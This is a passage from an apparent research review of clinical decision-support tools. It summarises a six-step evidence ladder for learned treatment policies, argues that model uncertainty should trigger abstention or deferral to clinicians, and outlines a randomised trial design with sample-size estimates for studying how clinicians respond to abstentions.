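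Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, places this problem in a wider argument about treatment policies learned from rewards. The argument applies equally to imitation policies. The ladder has six steps:

1. Define the decision, the possible actions and the goal in a way that makes clinical sense.
2. Check whether the records can support the intended comparison.
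3. Estimate the policy's value, with its uncertainty.
4. Test whether the result holds for different groups, hospitals and assumptions.
5. Study the tool prospectively in clinical work.
6. Monitor it after adoption.

Each step depends on the earlier ones and does not replace them. A high estimated value at the third step is no evidence that care will improve, because the estimate leaves out alert fatigue, errors in use and changes in clinicians' behavior. Zhao treats the clinician and the tool as a joint policy, since clinicians can accept, change, delay or ignore what the tool recommends. A study should record what the tool displayed, how long clinicians took to respond and how often they overrode it.

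Zhao also criticizes studies that measure uncertainty without specifying what the system should do about it. Uncertainty should determine whether the tool recommends an action, defers, collects more information, limits the available actions or calls a person. By this standard, showing a clinician "increase oxygen, 55% confidence" is incomplete if the tool would make the same recommendation at every confidence level. A tool that sometimes abstains may be more valuable than one that always advises. The right response also depends on whether the action is reversible. A badly timed reminder to exercise does little damage, while a wrong drug dose may be impossible to undo. The paper supports its standard with argument and a selective review of earlier work, but it has no new experiments and doesn't measure how much abstention helps.

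*Large language models in healthcare* reviewed 78 studies of medical language models and found that 69 used benchmarks or simulations, while only nine reported use in actual care. The primary-care and antibiotic studies also did not test their policies with clinicians at work, so neither establishes how a withheld recommendation affects patients.

A hospital could begin by running a tool with its output hidden from clinicians. This would show how often the tool abstains on current patients and whether its withheld recommendations would have been wrong, but not how clinicians respond to abstentions. To study their responses, the hospital could randomly display either nothing or a request for review each time the tool abstains, provided an ethics committee considered both displays acceptable. Reviewers who did not know which display the clinician saw could then judge the clinician's decisions.

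Such a trial would need about 900 abstentions for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clinicians' error rate from 20% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. If the tool abstains in one case out of ten, that means about 18,000 cases across the two displays. The number would be higher if each clinician contributed many cases, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. Clinicians who see requests for review in some cases may come to interpret the tool's silence differently in others, so it may be better to assign each clinician or ward to a single display.
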